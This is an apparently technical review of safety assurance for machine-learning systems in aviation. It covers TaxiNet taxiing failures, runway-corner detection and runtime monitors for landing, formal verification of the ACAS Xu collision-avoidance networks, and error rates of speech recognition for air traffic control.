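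Each run began with the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and pointing up to 30 degrees away from the runway's direction. The time of day ranged from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and a program also picked one of six types of cloud and an amount of rain. TaxiNet then steered for 30 seconds. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. Many runs started further out, so the researchers required the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres in the first ten seconds and stay there.

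With TaxiNet, the aircraft met this requirement in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Ordinary taxiing would probably produce fewer failures, because few aircraft start 8 metres off the centreline or at a 30-degree angle to it. But the researchers had chosen the limits so that a correct controller could always succeed. When they reran the failures with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, which shows that the network caused every failure.

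TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the centreline in the dim light of early morning. Aircraft also veered off completely when they started near a point about 1,450 metres along the test runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts its markings.

The third cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. On clear days TaxiNet did badly between 2 and 3 p.m., although the images were bright and it did very well at noon, when they were brightest. Dark clouds improved its afternoon results. When Fremont and colleagues repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared.

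The researchers then retrained the network with the same number of images, drawn from the whole range of conditions.

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

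Retraining on a wider range of conditions removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, which suggests that those failures were caused by a distribution shift. This is an inference, because the paper does not list the conditions in the original training set.

The intersection was harder to fix. The version with extra intersection images rarely left the runway there but still strayed several metres, and it did worse than the other retrained versions elsewhere. When the researchers added intersection images and further trained the network that had scored 82%, its score fell to 73%. With a fixed network and a limited number of images, improving performance in one place can worsen it in another. Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody meant to deploy.

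### When a small error does more harm than a large one

Suppose TaxiNet's aircraft is on the centreline and the network's estimate of the offset is wrong by 5 metres for one second. The equations above give a steering angle of 3.7 degrees. If the estimates are correct after that, the aircraft drifts about 0.6 metres off the line before it returns.

If the network's estimate of the offset is wrong by only 2 metres, but in the same direction in every image, the controller steers until the estimate is zero and keeps the aircraft 2 metres from the real centreline. This breaks Boeing's limit, even though the larger error does not. A constant heading error is just as harmful. If the heading estimate is always off by 3 degrees in the same direction, the two terms of the steering rule cancel when the aircraft is 0.44 × 3 / 0.74 ≈ 1.8 metres from the centreline.

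In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) calculated the starting positions and headings from which TaxiNet would steer a simulated aircraft off the runway within ten seconds. They worked backwards from the runway's edge, which took about 15 hours, because they estimated that simulating a million runs would take about 70 days. Some positions where the network made large errors were safe because later steering corrected them, while small errors at other positions took the aircraft off the runway.

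In one morning run, the network mistook a stripe near the side of the runway for the centreline. The controller steered towards the stripe, as designed, and the aircraft left the runway. At night, a run from the same starting point ended safely because the stripe was too dark for the network to detect. From another starting point, the morning run succeeded, but the night run failed because the network could no longer detect the real centreline. Darkness can therefore make a vision system better or worse, depending on which markings it hides.

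The two TaxiNet studies disagree about shadows. Chakraborty and colleagues saw the aircraft's shadow in their evening images but found little effect on the results. However, they counted a failure only when the aircraft left the runway, whose edge was 10 metres from the centreline. A shadow that pulled the aircraft 3 metres off the centreline would be a failure by Boeing's standard but not by theirs. The groups may also have used differently trained networks.

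Every TaxiNet result so far comes from images generated by the X-Plane flight simulator. Akinwande and colleagues replace the camera with a compact mathematical model so that software can analyse the whole control loop, but they caution that there is no formal guarantee that such a model matches the camera.

### From runway corners to a position

Landing requires knowing the aircraft's position in three dimensions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage method for estimating it.

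First, a detector finds the runway and crops the image to it. A second network then locates the runway's four corners. For each corner, it produces a coarse grid of scores, converts them to probabilities and takes the weighted average position, so the estimate can fall between two pixels. Finally, a conventional program looks up the corners' real coordinates and searches for the camera position and orientation that would make them appear where the network located them.

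An example with assumed dimensions shows how much a pixel matters. Take a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long, and a camera with a 60-degree view spread over 3,000 pixels. The camera's focal length in pixels is

f = 1,500 / tan 30° ≈ 2,600

When an aircraft is one nautical mile (1,852 metres) from the near end of a 45-metre-wide runway, that end appears about f × 45 / 1,852 ≈ 63 pixels wide in the camera image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the network places the two corners of that end 3 pixels too close together, the runway looks smaller, and the calculated distance increases to 1,944 metres, an error of 92 metres.

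The sideways position depends on perspective. From a point on the extended centreline, the far end of the runway appears directly above the near end. From one side, the two are out of line by a horizontal gap of u pixels. For distance D and runway length R, the sideways offset is

x = u · D(D + R) / (f · R)

At one nautical mile, an error of 1 pixel in u moves the estimate by about 1.2 metres, and an error of 3 pixels moves it by about 3.5 metres.

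| Distance to the runway | Width of its near end in the image | Distance error if the width is 1 pixel too small | Sideways error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 21 pixels | 277 m | 6.1 m |
| 1 nautical mile | 63 pixels | 30 m | 1.2 m |
| ¼ nautical mile | 253 pixels | 1.8 m | 0.2 m |

These figures are only a guide, because the real calculation fits all four corners at once. But they show that the same network error becomes less harmful as the aircraft approaches, provided the network keeps finding the corners.

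Valentin and colleagues report a mean corner error of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on which of three standard networks they used. With a more conventional last stage, the errors ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 pixels. Valentin and colleagues appear to have divided their images at random between training and testing, which may understate the errors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) avoided a random split on similar data because images of one runway look so alike that the test would contain near-copies of the training images. The errors could be larger at an airport that is not in the training images.

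Simulators make these errors easy to measure. *PASS* (2026), a simulation system for approaches in very poor visibility, records the camera's true position at each moment and calculates where the runway's corners should appear in the image. The error is the distance between each calculated corner and the detected one. The system can also add birds that hide part of the runway while keeping the flight path the same, which isolates the effect of the birds.

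### Unseen airports, haze and real cameras

Most of the landing studies here use LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public image dataset that contains synthetic pictures from Google Earth and hand-labelled footage of real landings. Its successor, *LARD 2.0* (2026), covers hundreds of major airports with several runways and defines more precisely the part of the approach where a detector should work. It also notes that most earlier papers on vision-based landing released neither their code nor their trained models, so other groups cannot easily check their results.

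Dario and colleagues trained a small, fast detector on synthetic LARD images of 22 runways, validated it on five more runways, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. It missed a runway or made a false detection in about 20% of the test images. They defined the operational design domain as a normal approach in clear daylight with the whole runway in view. Only 64% of LARD's own training images met the part of this definition that they could check, the aircraft's position and attitude. They discarded the rest before training but kept images outside the domain in the test set.

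A detection counted as correct if the predicted box around the runway overlapped the true box by at least 70% of their combined area. Many studies accept 50%. Even under this stricter standard, a box 63 pixels wide in the example above could be 11 pixels too far to one side and still pass. At one nautical mile, an error of that size in a corner would correspond to several metres. A correct detection therefore narrows the area for the corner network to process, but does not by itself make the position accurate.

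Dario and colleagues altered the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The share of images on which the detector made errors rose from 20% to as much as 29% in fog, 41% behind simulated frosted glass, 61% with excessive brightness, 62% with poor focus and 82% with electronic noise.

The result for fog may be too optimistic because the researchers added the fog to finished pictures. Real fog hides distant objects first, so the far end of a runway, which the position calculation needs, would fade before the near end. Night landings are outside the detector's stated domain, so its scores don't show how well it works at night.

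The study also left out LARD's real footage, because the detector had been trained only on synthetic images and would have needed extra adaptation. Valentin and colleagues likewise call for further tests on real images. So neither study measures the gap between synthetic images and camera footage from real approaches.

In *FalconWing* (2025), a very light model aircraft used a camera and a learned controller to land itself indoors on a runway 2 metres wide. It succeeded in all ten simulated landings and eight of ten real ones. In both failures, a person had handed over control with the nose pointing steeply down, and the analogue video flickered. Ten real landings are too few to compare the simulated and real success rates precisely, because eight successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

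### Altered images and misleading markings

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for sequences of image disturbances that would make a simulated taxiing aircraft fail. The disturbances their method found were more probable than those found by simpler searches. They also point out that a guarantee about one image does not cover a sequence of images.

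Fremont and colleagues drew a tyre mark on the simulated runway and varied its position and appearance, but it affected TaxiNet so little that they dropped it from the study. Two ordinary runway features, the side stripe and the intersection, harmed TaxiNet's performance much more.

### What the landing monitors caught

Dario and colleagues tested three runtime monitors on their runway detector:

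- A domain check rejected images from positions or attitudes outside the normal approach.
- An image check compared brightness, colour saturation, complexity and the amount of edges with the training images and rejected extreme values. This is a simple form of out-of-distribution detection.
- A network check compared numbers inside the detector with those recorded during correct detections.

Together they caught 48% of the images with errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images that the detector had handled correctly. The paper gives both counts as shares of all images. Recalculated, they also show how often the detector is wrong on the images that get through:

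| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain check | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image check | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network check | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The results in the last column are disappointing. The three monitors together rejected about 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. More than one in six of the accepted outputs were still wrong. The network check was the most selective, with errors nearly twice as common among the images it rejected as among all images.

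Besides catching errors, a domain check shows when a system is outside its approved conditions. The system should then be switched off even if it happens to be right, because nobody has shown that it will stay right. But the image check had a similar record, and it was meant to find unfamiliar images on which the detector was likely to fail.

The tests with altered images show what the image check really measures.

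| Alteration | Images with errors | Errors caught by the image check | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Slightly poor focus | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Slight extra brightness | 28% | 85% | 80% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Slight electronic noise | 32% | 100% | almost 100% |

In each row, the check rejected good and bad outputs at nearly the same rate. It rejected outputs based on how the image looked, whether or not the detector had made a mistake. In heavy fog, it caught almost every error because it rejected almost every output. It rejected few outputs under medium frosted-glass blur, probably because this blur barely changes the four properties that the check measures.

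Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for abnormal images because such images are rare. That is reasonable for a broken camera, but fog can last for a whole approach. A monitor that rejected nearly every image in fog would leave the crew without the system when they could see least. The researchers do conclude that these monitors reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use.

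In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) found a similar weakness with aerial photographs of coasts and other land, rather than runways. One of their networks classified 98% of familiar images correctly but only 84% of images from another collection. They then tested six methods of detecting whether a single image came from the unfamiliar collection. When set to recognise 95% of the images from one collection, every method misjudged at least 83% of those from the other.

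Statistical tests on batches of 16 to 64 images did much better, and one was reliable even with 16. But at an assumed rate of ten images a second, collecting 16 images takes 1.6 seconds and collecting 64 takes 6.4 seconds. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second would travel about 110 and 450 metres, respectively, before the test could begin.

### Checking the corners against the runway

Valentin and colleagues have a different kind of monitor, which uses the runway's known shape. Their network estimates the location of each runway corner and gives the uncertainty of each estimate as a standard deviation in pixels. These uncertainties were close to the actual errors but somewhat too small, and the researchers suggest raising them by about 20%. They also warn that on unfamiliar images the network may give wrong locations with low uncertainty, so the system cannot rely on the stated uncertainty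 alone.

The monitor adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal. The conventional program calculates the aircraft's position from the four detected corners, then works out where the corners should appear from there. If r is the remaining mismatch in a coordinate and σ its stated uncertainty, the monitor adds up the squared ratios:

T = Σ (r / σ)²

Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. If the stated uncertainties are right, T exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/2) when nothing is wrong.

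The researchers tested a common mistake, in which the network puts the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position makes such a runway match the map. They imposed this error on all their validation images, and T was clearly higher than for normal outputs. They published the two distributions of T but not the percentage of errors caught or good outputs rejected.

The system runs at 30 or more images a second. If images were independent, limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a threshold of t ≈ 23, so the alarm would sound only when a mismatch reached almost five standard deviations. In the example geometry at one nautical mile, a 184-metre error at the far end of the runway corresponds to only about 2 pixels. With a typical uncertainty of 1 pixel, T would stay below 9 and the error would go undetected. The clear separation in the experiment presumably came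 from runways, distances or smaller uncertainties that made the mismatch easier to detect.

The monitor can't detect mutually consistent errors at any threshold. If the network shifts all four corners to where they would appear from another aircraft position, the mismatch is zero and the monitor accepts a wrong answer. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A parallel runway of the same size would be an extreme case. If the network marked that runway's corners perfectly, they would fit the expected shape, and the aircraft would line up with the wrong runway. Satellite navigation could reveal that error.

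### A monitor that predicts where the aircraft will go

Chakraborty and colleagues trained a second network to monitor TaxiNet by recognising dangerous images. They labelled an image as dangerous if it came from a position where an aircraft using TaxiNet would eventually leave the runway, even if TaxiNet's error in that image was small. They trained the monitor on morning and night images from three runways, and tested it on evening images from those three and from two new ones, at Newark and San Francisco.

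On average, the classifier caught 98.0% of the dangerous images and classified 94.3% of all images correctly. A more cautious version used a threshold that should catch 99.5% of dangerous images as long as new images resemble the old ones. It caught 99.2%, slightly below the target, and overall accuracy fell to 89.8%. At San Francisco, the cautious version caught 99.9% of dangerous images but classified only about 71% of all images correctly, and nearly all its mistakes there were false alarms.

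The taxiing monitor performed much better than the landing monitors, but the comparison is unfair because it was trained on labelled failures of the system it guards, in the same simulator that produced the tests. It still missed some failures. One test runway had yellow lines that confused TaxiNet, and the monitor's training data included no yellow lines. It also made mistakes near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, where two almost identical images can lead to opposite outcomes.

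The same study tested a popular alternative, in which several networks estimate the offset and a large difference between their estimates raises the alarm. Five versions of TaxiNet with different starting values gave similar but wrong estimates in some positions and widely different estimates in some safe ones.

The researchers also tested fallbacks, including one in which the aircraft slowed by 0.01 metres per second each time the monitor flagged an image. This cut the share of starting conditions that led off the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%. The braking was gentle, since at the 25 images a second that the system could process, an aircraft would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop from its normal taxiing speed. Harder braking would probably prevent more of the remaining failures, but at San Francisco the aircraft would often brake for no reason.

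## Mathematical checks of neural networks for collision avoidance

Simulation can test a vision network in only some of the situations it could face. In *formal verification*, a program called a verifier either proves that a network meets a requirement for every input in a stated range or finds an input for which it doesn't. Researchers have tried this most often on a set of small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that gives uncrewed aircraft turning instructions to avoid other aircraft.

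### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Its designers did not write turning rules by hand. They had a computer work out a score for each possible advisory in each situation, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts, and stored the scores in a table. Once a second, the system looks up the current situation, which has seven inputs:

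| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from the aircraft with the system (the ownship) to the other aircraft (the intruder) |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder |
| τ | Seconds until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation |
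| a_prev | The previous advisory |

The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn; weak left and weak right, which are turns of 1.5 degrees per second; and strong left and strong right, which are turns of 3 degrees per second.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains why the table's size was a problem. The table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. After engineers thinned it out by a factor of 180, it still held scores for 120 million situations. With five scores per situation and four bytes per score, that is 2.4 gigabytes. Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and older avionics would need a version below about 120 megabytes.

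The researchers therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It had about 600,000 adjustable numbers and took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. But producing an advisory took 50 times as long as with the table, so they replaced the network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each small network takes the other five inputs and returns five scores. The versions that other groups later verified each have 300 neurons, in six hidden layers of 50.

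The first set of 45 networks led to about 25% more near mid-air collisions in simulation than the table did. One cause was a penalty in the table that made some scores jump, which a small network reproduces badly. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had ordinary code add it to the network's output afterwards. With this and another change to the training, the risk of a near mid-air collision in 10 million simulated encounters fell to 1.45 in 10,000, about the same as the table's 1.47. The networks reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

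These networks were research prototypes, not the fielded ACAS Xu. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls them an "early prototype" and says that the development of ACAS Xu had until then focused on the table. A flaw in the networks is therefore not evidence of a flaw in the operational system.

### What a verifier proves

A property of a network N has the form

for every input x in a region R, the output N(x) satisfies a condition C

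One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder close ahead and flying towards the ownship. With distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, the region R is

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

In these networks the advisory with the lowest score wins, so the condition C is

score(clear of conflict) > the lowest score among the four turns

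This means the network must never advise "clear of conflict" in this situation. The verifier searches for a *counterexample*, an input in R for which the network gives that advice. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in R, including the infinitely many that are never tested.

A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Its neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), the type used in the ACAS Xu networks, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

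h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose the output y must not exceed 1.2 for any x between 0 and 2. A quick check bounds each neuron separately. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1, y can't exceed 2. This bound is too loose to show whether y stays within 1.2, because it doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same x.

An exact check looks at whether each neuron is on or off. As x is never negative here, h₁ always equals x. That leaves two cases for h₂:

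- If x ≤ 1, then h₂ = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≥ 1, then h₂ = x − 1 and y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is also at most 1.

The property holds. If the limit were 0.9, it would fail, and x = 0.95 would be a counterexample. Someone who tested only x = 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 would get outputs of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and miss the failure.

Each neuron that can be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons can produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, by temporarily allowing a neuron's output not to match its input while it searches for a solution. It corrects these mismatches during the search and splits a neuron into its two cases only after correcting that neuron five times. It also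 keeps narrowing the range of each value, as the hand check did for h₁. Often, once it had split about a tenth of the neurons, these ranges determined whether each of the others was on or off.

### What Reluplex found

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held in 41, no answer in time for 4 |
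| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held in 1, failed in 35 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held in all |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, slower and flying away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held in all |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. A particular advisory in a particular situation | 1 each | Held |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
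| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed |

Property 8 concerns an intruder behind the ownship and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction, with about 100 seconds left before they lose vertical separation. The ownship is already turning gently left. In the counterexample, the network advises a right turn or a strong left turn instead. An aircraft that followed this advice would change course abruptly for a threat that is still far off. The advice also contradicted the table, a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining the network.

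The 35 failures of property 2 matter less, though they look much worse. In these cases the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away and far slower, but "clear of conflict" gets the worst score of the five advisories. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and all 36 networks they checked are for aircraft that are already turning. On that view, the property was wrong and the networks did not need to change. Their judgement is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the result, and a verifier cannot help with it.

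Katz and colleagues also tested one network for brittleness by checking, at five inputs, whether moving every input value by up to δ could change the advisory. For three inputs, the advisory could not change at any δ they tried, up to 0.1. For the other two, it could change at δ = 0.05 but not at 0.025. If δ is measured on the scale used in training, where each input value's full range has length 1, then 0.05 corresponds to about 3,000 feet of distance. Any sensible policy must switch from left to right somewhere, and the correct advisory also changes near that boundary, so these two results don't prove that the network is brittle.

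### Why one good decision does not make a safe flight

All 42 networks that Katz and colleagues checked for property 3 satisfied it, but the property offers an aircraft little protection. The two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In 0.93 seconds, a strong turn at 980 feet per second moves the ownship sideways by

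½ · 980 · 0.052 · 0.93² ≈ 22 feet

where 0.052 is the turn rate in radians per second. Researchers in this field count anything closer than 500 feet horizontally, at the same height, as a near mid-air collision. The network's advice is correct but comes far too late, and the property does not cover the advice it gave during the previous minute.

A useful guarantee would cover the whole encounter. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the aircraft never collide when the network operates in a closed loop.

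### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran chose assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship also keeps its speed, has perfect sensors, and follows every advisory exactly and at once. An encounter begins more than 60,760 feet apart, or ten nautical miles, which is just beyond the networks' range. Going forwards from every possible start would take too long, so they worked backwards:

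1. They divided all possible collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. This gave 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier situations to a grid, ran the network on each grid point, and kept only the ones in which it gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
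4. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier situations remain for any group, the rounded system is safe. If the trail leads back to a start beyond ten nautical miles, the rounded system can collide.
5. In that case, they replayed the encounter with the original network and no rounding. If the aircraft still collided, they had a real counterexample. Otherwise they used a finer grid.

Because of the rounding, a finite number of inputs covers every situation. The method only has to run the network, whatever the network's size or design.

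The search usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four:

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final distance (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder from the front left | 140 | 1,113 | 309 |
| Intruder from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 254 |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 498.5 |
| Slower intruder | 111 | 390 | Under 500 |

The intruder from behind is the most worrying case. The ownship was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the published starting positions imply that the two would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight. Instead, the network advised a weak right turn for most of a minute, and the ownship turned almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path.

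When the intruder came from the front left, the network also advised a weak right turn as soon as the intruder was in range. Under Bak and Tran's equations of motion, a steady strong turn in either direction from that moment would have kept the aircraft roughly 4,000 feet apart or more. The choice of turn therefore contributed to the failure at least as much as the range, which Bak and Tran suggest extending so that the turn can begin earlier.

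The fast ownship missed the safety limit by only 1.5 feet. With the slower intruder, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right when the intruder passed directly behind the ownship. At that point the intruder's direction, θ, jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the aircraft has barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. If so, the way engineers chose to represent the angle makes the network brittle, because a tiny change in the aircraft's position can change the advisory sharply. The speeds in this encounter, about 66 and 231 knots, are also the most ordinary of the four. The intruders in the other three encounters fly at 650 knots or more.

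Random simulation would have missed most of these failures. In 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at the same height, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions on average. Even in 150 million, no collision involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second. Simulation can show how rare the failures are, which a single counterexample can't. But the average risk can be low even if the system causes some collisions that would not have happened without it.

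The researchers also proved that the aircraft never collide if the ownship flies at 1,000 feet per second or faster, at least at the one-second intervals that the study checked. This proof needed 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes, and it applies only to the version of the system that rounds its inputs. The guarantee fails between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so these results don't show that the table would have done better. A network trained to copy a table may also copy its mistakes.

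### What a proof leaves out

The real system does not simply follow the network's lowest score. Its sensors are imperfect, so it considers several possible positions for the intruder, gives each a weight and averages the scores. A property can hold at every one of these positions and still fail for the average. Take two equally likely positions, with the lowest score winning and made-up numbers:

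| | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder slightly to the right | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Intruder slightly to the left | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | **2** | 5 | 5 |

A turn scores best at each position, as property 3 would require, but when the scores are averaged, "clear of conflict" scores best and the aircraft flies straight ahead. The design Julian and colleagues describe also adds hand-written penalties to the network's scores and combines the scores when there are several intruders. A proof about the network alone does not cover these steps.

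Rounding errors cause another gap between a proof and the network in use. Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different sums. When two advisories have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one the network selects. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed and corrected its calculation whenever the accumulated error became too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct proof. One remedy is to prove a stricter property, in which the right advisory's score must beat every other score by more than the largest possible rounding error.

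Verifiers can also have bugs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One early-stage tool did so 955 times, while the overall winner did so once.

To check a network mathematically, someone must first state the property to be proved in mathematical terms. This is feasible for ACAS Xu because "close ahead and approaching" translates into limits on five physical quantities. Nobody can write similar limits on pixel values that cover all images of a wet runway, so proofs about TaxiNet rely on a model of the camera that may not match the real one.

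### Tables and runtime checks as a backup

Defenders of such networks can reply that no engineer would let one steer an aircraft unsupervised. One option is to carry the original table as well and use it whenever the two disagree, but an aircraft with room for the table doesn't need a network, because the networks were built to save that space.

If software rounds every input to a fixed grid before the network runs, the network can receive only a finite list of inputs, and engineers can check its answer to each one in advance. Bak and Tran point out that such a system "behaves like a large lookup table", which could make it attractive for certification, and it would still need only a few megabytes. Rounding reduces performance somewhat, since Julian and colleagues credit part of their networks' success to smooth transitions between table entries. It also does not make the system safe, as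 Bak and Tran's search found collisions in the rounded version too.

A runtime monitor could instead use simple geometry. Let (x, y) be the intruder's position relative to the ownship and (u, w) its relative velocity. If both aircraft fly straight on, their closest distance will be

d = |x·w − y·u| / √(u² + w²)

In the encounter with the intruder from behind, d was about 4,250 feet when the network first advised a turn. Nine seconds later it was about 2,900 feet, and after 22 seconds about 1,400. A few lines of ordinary code could have detected that the advice was making things worse and cancelled the turn more than half a minute before the collision.

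A check that blocked every turn that reduces d would also block some good turns. A good turn sometimes takes the ownship across the intruder's path to the safer side, and d then falls to zero before it rises again. The check would also rely on the same position data as the network, so a sensor error could make both wrong. The check is a useful safeguard against bad advice from the network, but engineers would have to test the two together.

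### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex, which needed more than four days of computing for property 1 alone. The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu problems, based on the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Some of the progress is due to faster hardware, as all three tools ran on graphics processors.

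Interest in the field is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight participating teams in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues count eleven in 2026. Vibecheck, one of the three tools with a perfect ACAS Xu score, is "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote much of the program from a person's instructions. It finished second overall and is not on the list of tools that gave wrong answers.

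The tools also do well on networks for another aviation task. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor data, and seven tools solved all 62 problems based on them.

Image networks are harder to check. On a set of problems with networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes, the best tool solved 80%. It solved 63% of another set, which the organisers deliberately filled with difficult cases. For each problem, the tool only has to determine whether tiny changes to the pixels of one photograph can change the network's answer. The competition's object detection task uses images of 52 × 52 pixels and a much smaller network than the original detector, whereas a landing camera may produce images thousands of pixels wide.

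At present, a verifier that reports a failure must provide a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network, but it can report that a property is proven without showing why. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check, which would reduce the need to trust the verifiers.

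## Tests of speech recognition and language models on aviation tasks

Researchers test speech software on recordings and count the mistakes. They can't verify it the way they verify a collision avoidance network, which receives only a few numbers, because nobody can list every way a controller might sound over a noisy radio. A *speech recogniser* turns sound into text. A *language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. It can answer questions, or pick out the aircraft and the runway from a transcript. Developers hope to combine the two to check whether pilots repeat instructions correctly, fill in controllers' displays, and play the pilots in controller training.

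### One wrong word in nine

Researchers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate. They compare its output with a person's transcript of the same recording and count the words that it substituted, deleted or inserted:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Take the instruction "Speedbird four two descend flight level one two zero", which tells a British Airways flight to descend to about 12,000 feet. If the recogniser outputs "one one zero" at the end, one word in nine is wrong and the word error rate is 11%. The altitude is now 1,000 feet too low, which is all the vertical spacing that normally separates two airliners. Other errors with the same score do no harm:

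| Recogniser's output | Word error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speedbird four two descend level one two zero | 11% | None |
| Speedbird four two descend flight level one **one** zero | 11% | Altitude wrong by 1,000 feet |
| Speedbird **five** two descend flight level one two zero | 11% | Instruction assigned to another aircraft |
| Speedbird 42 descend flight level 120 | 56% | None |

The last output is correct, but its digits count as two substitutions and three deletions. Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert (2026) note in *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?* that Whisper, OpenAI's widely used general recogniser, writes digits and punctuation.

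Researchers can convert the reference and machine transcripts to one format before scoring, but they don't all do it the same way. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a simulator for training controllers, quotes a 24% error rate for untuned Whisper on ATCO2, a collection of real radio recordings. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates between 79% and 96% on ATCO2, depending on the version of Whisper. A gap that large probably comes from the scoring as much as from the recognisers, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

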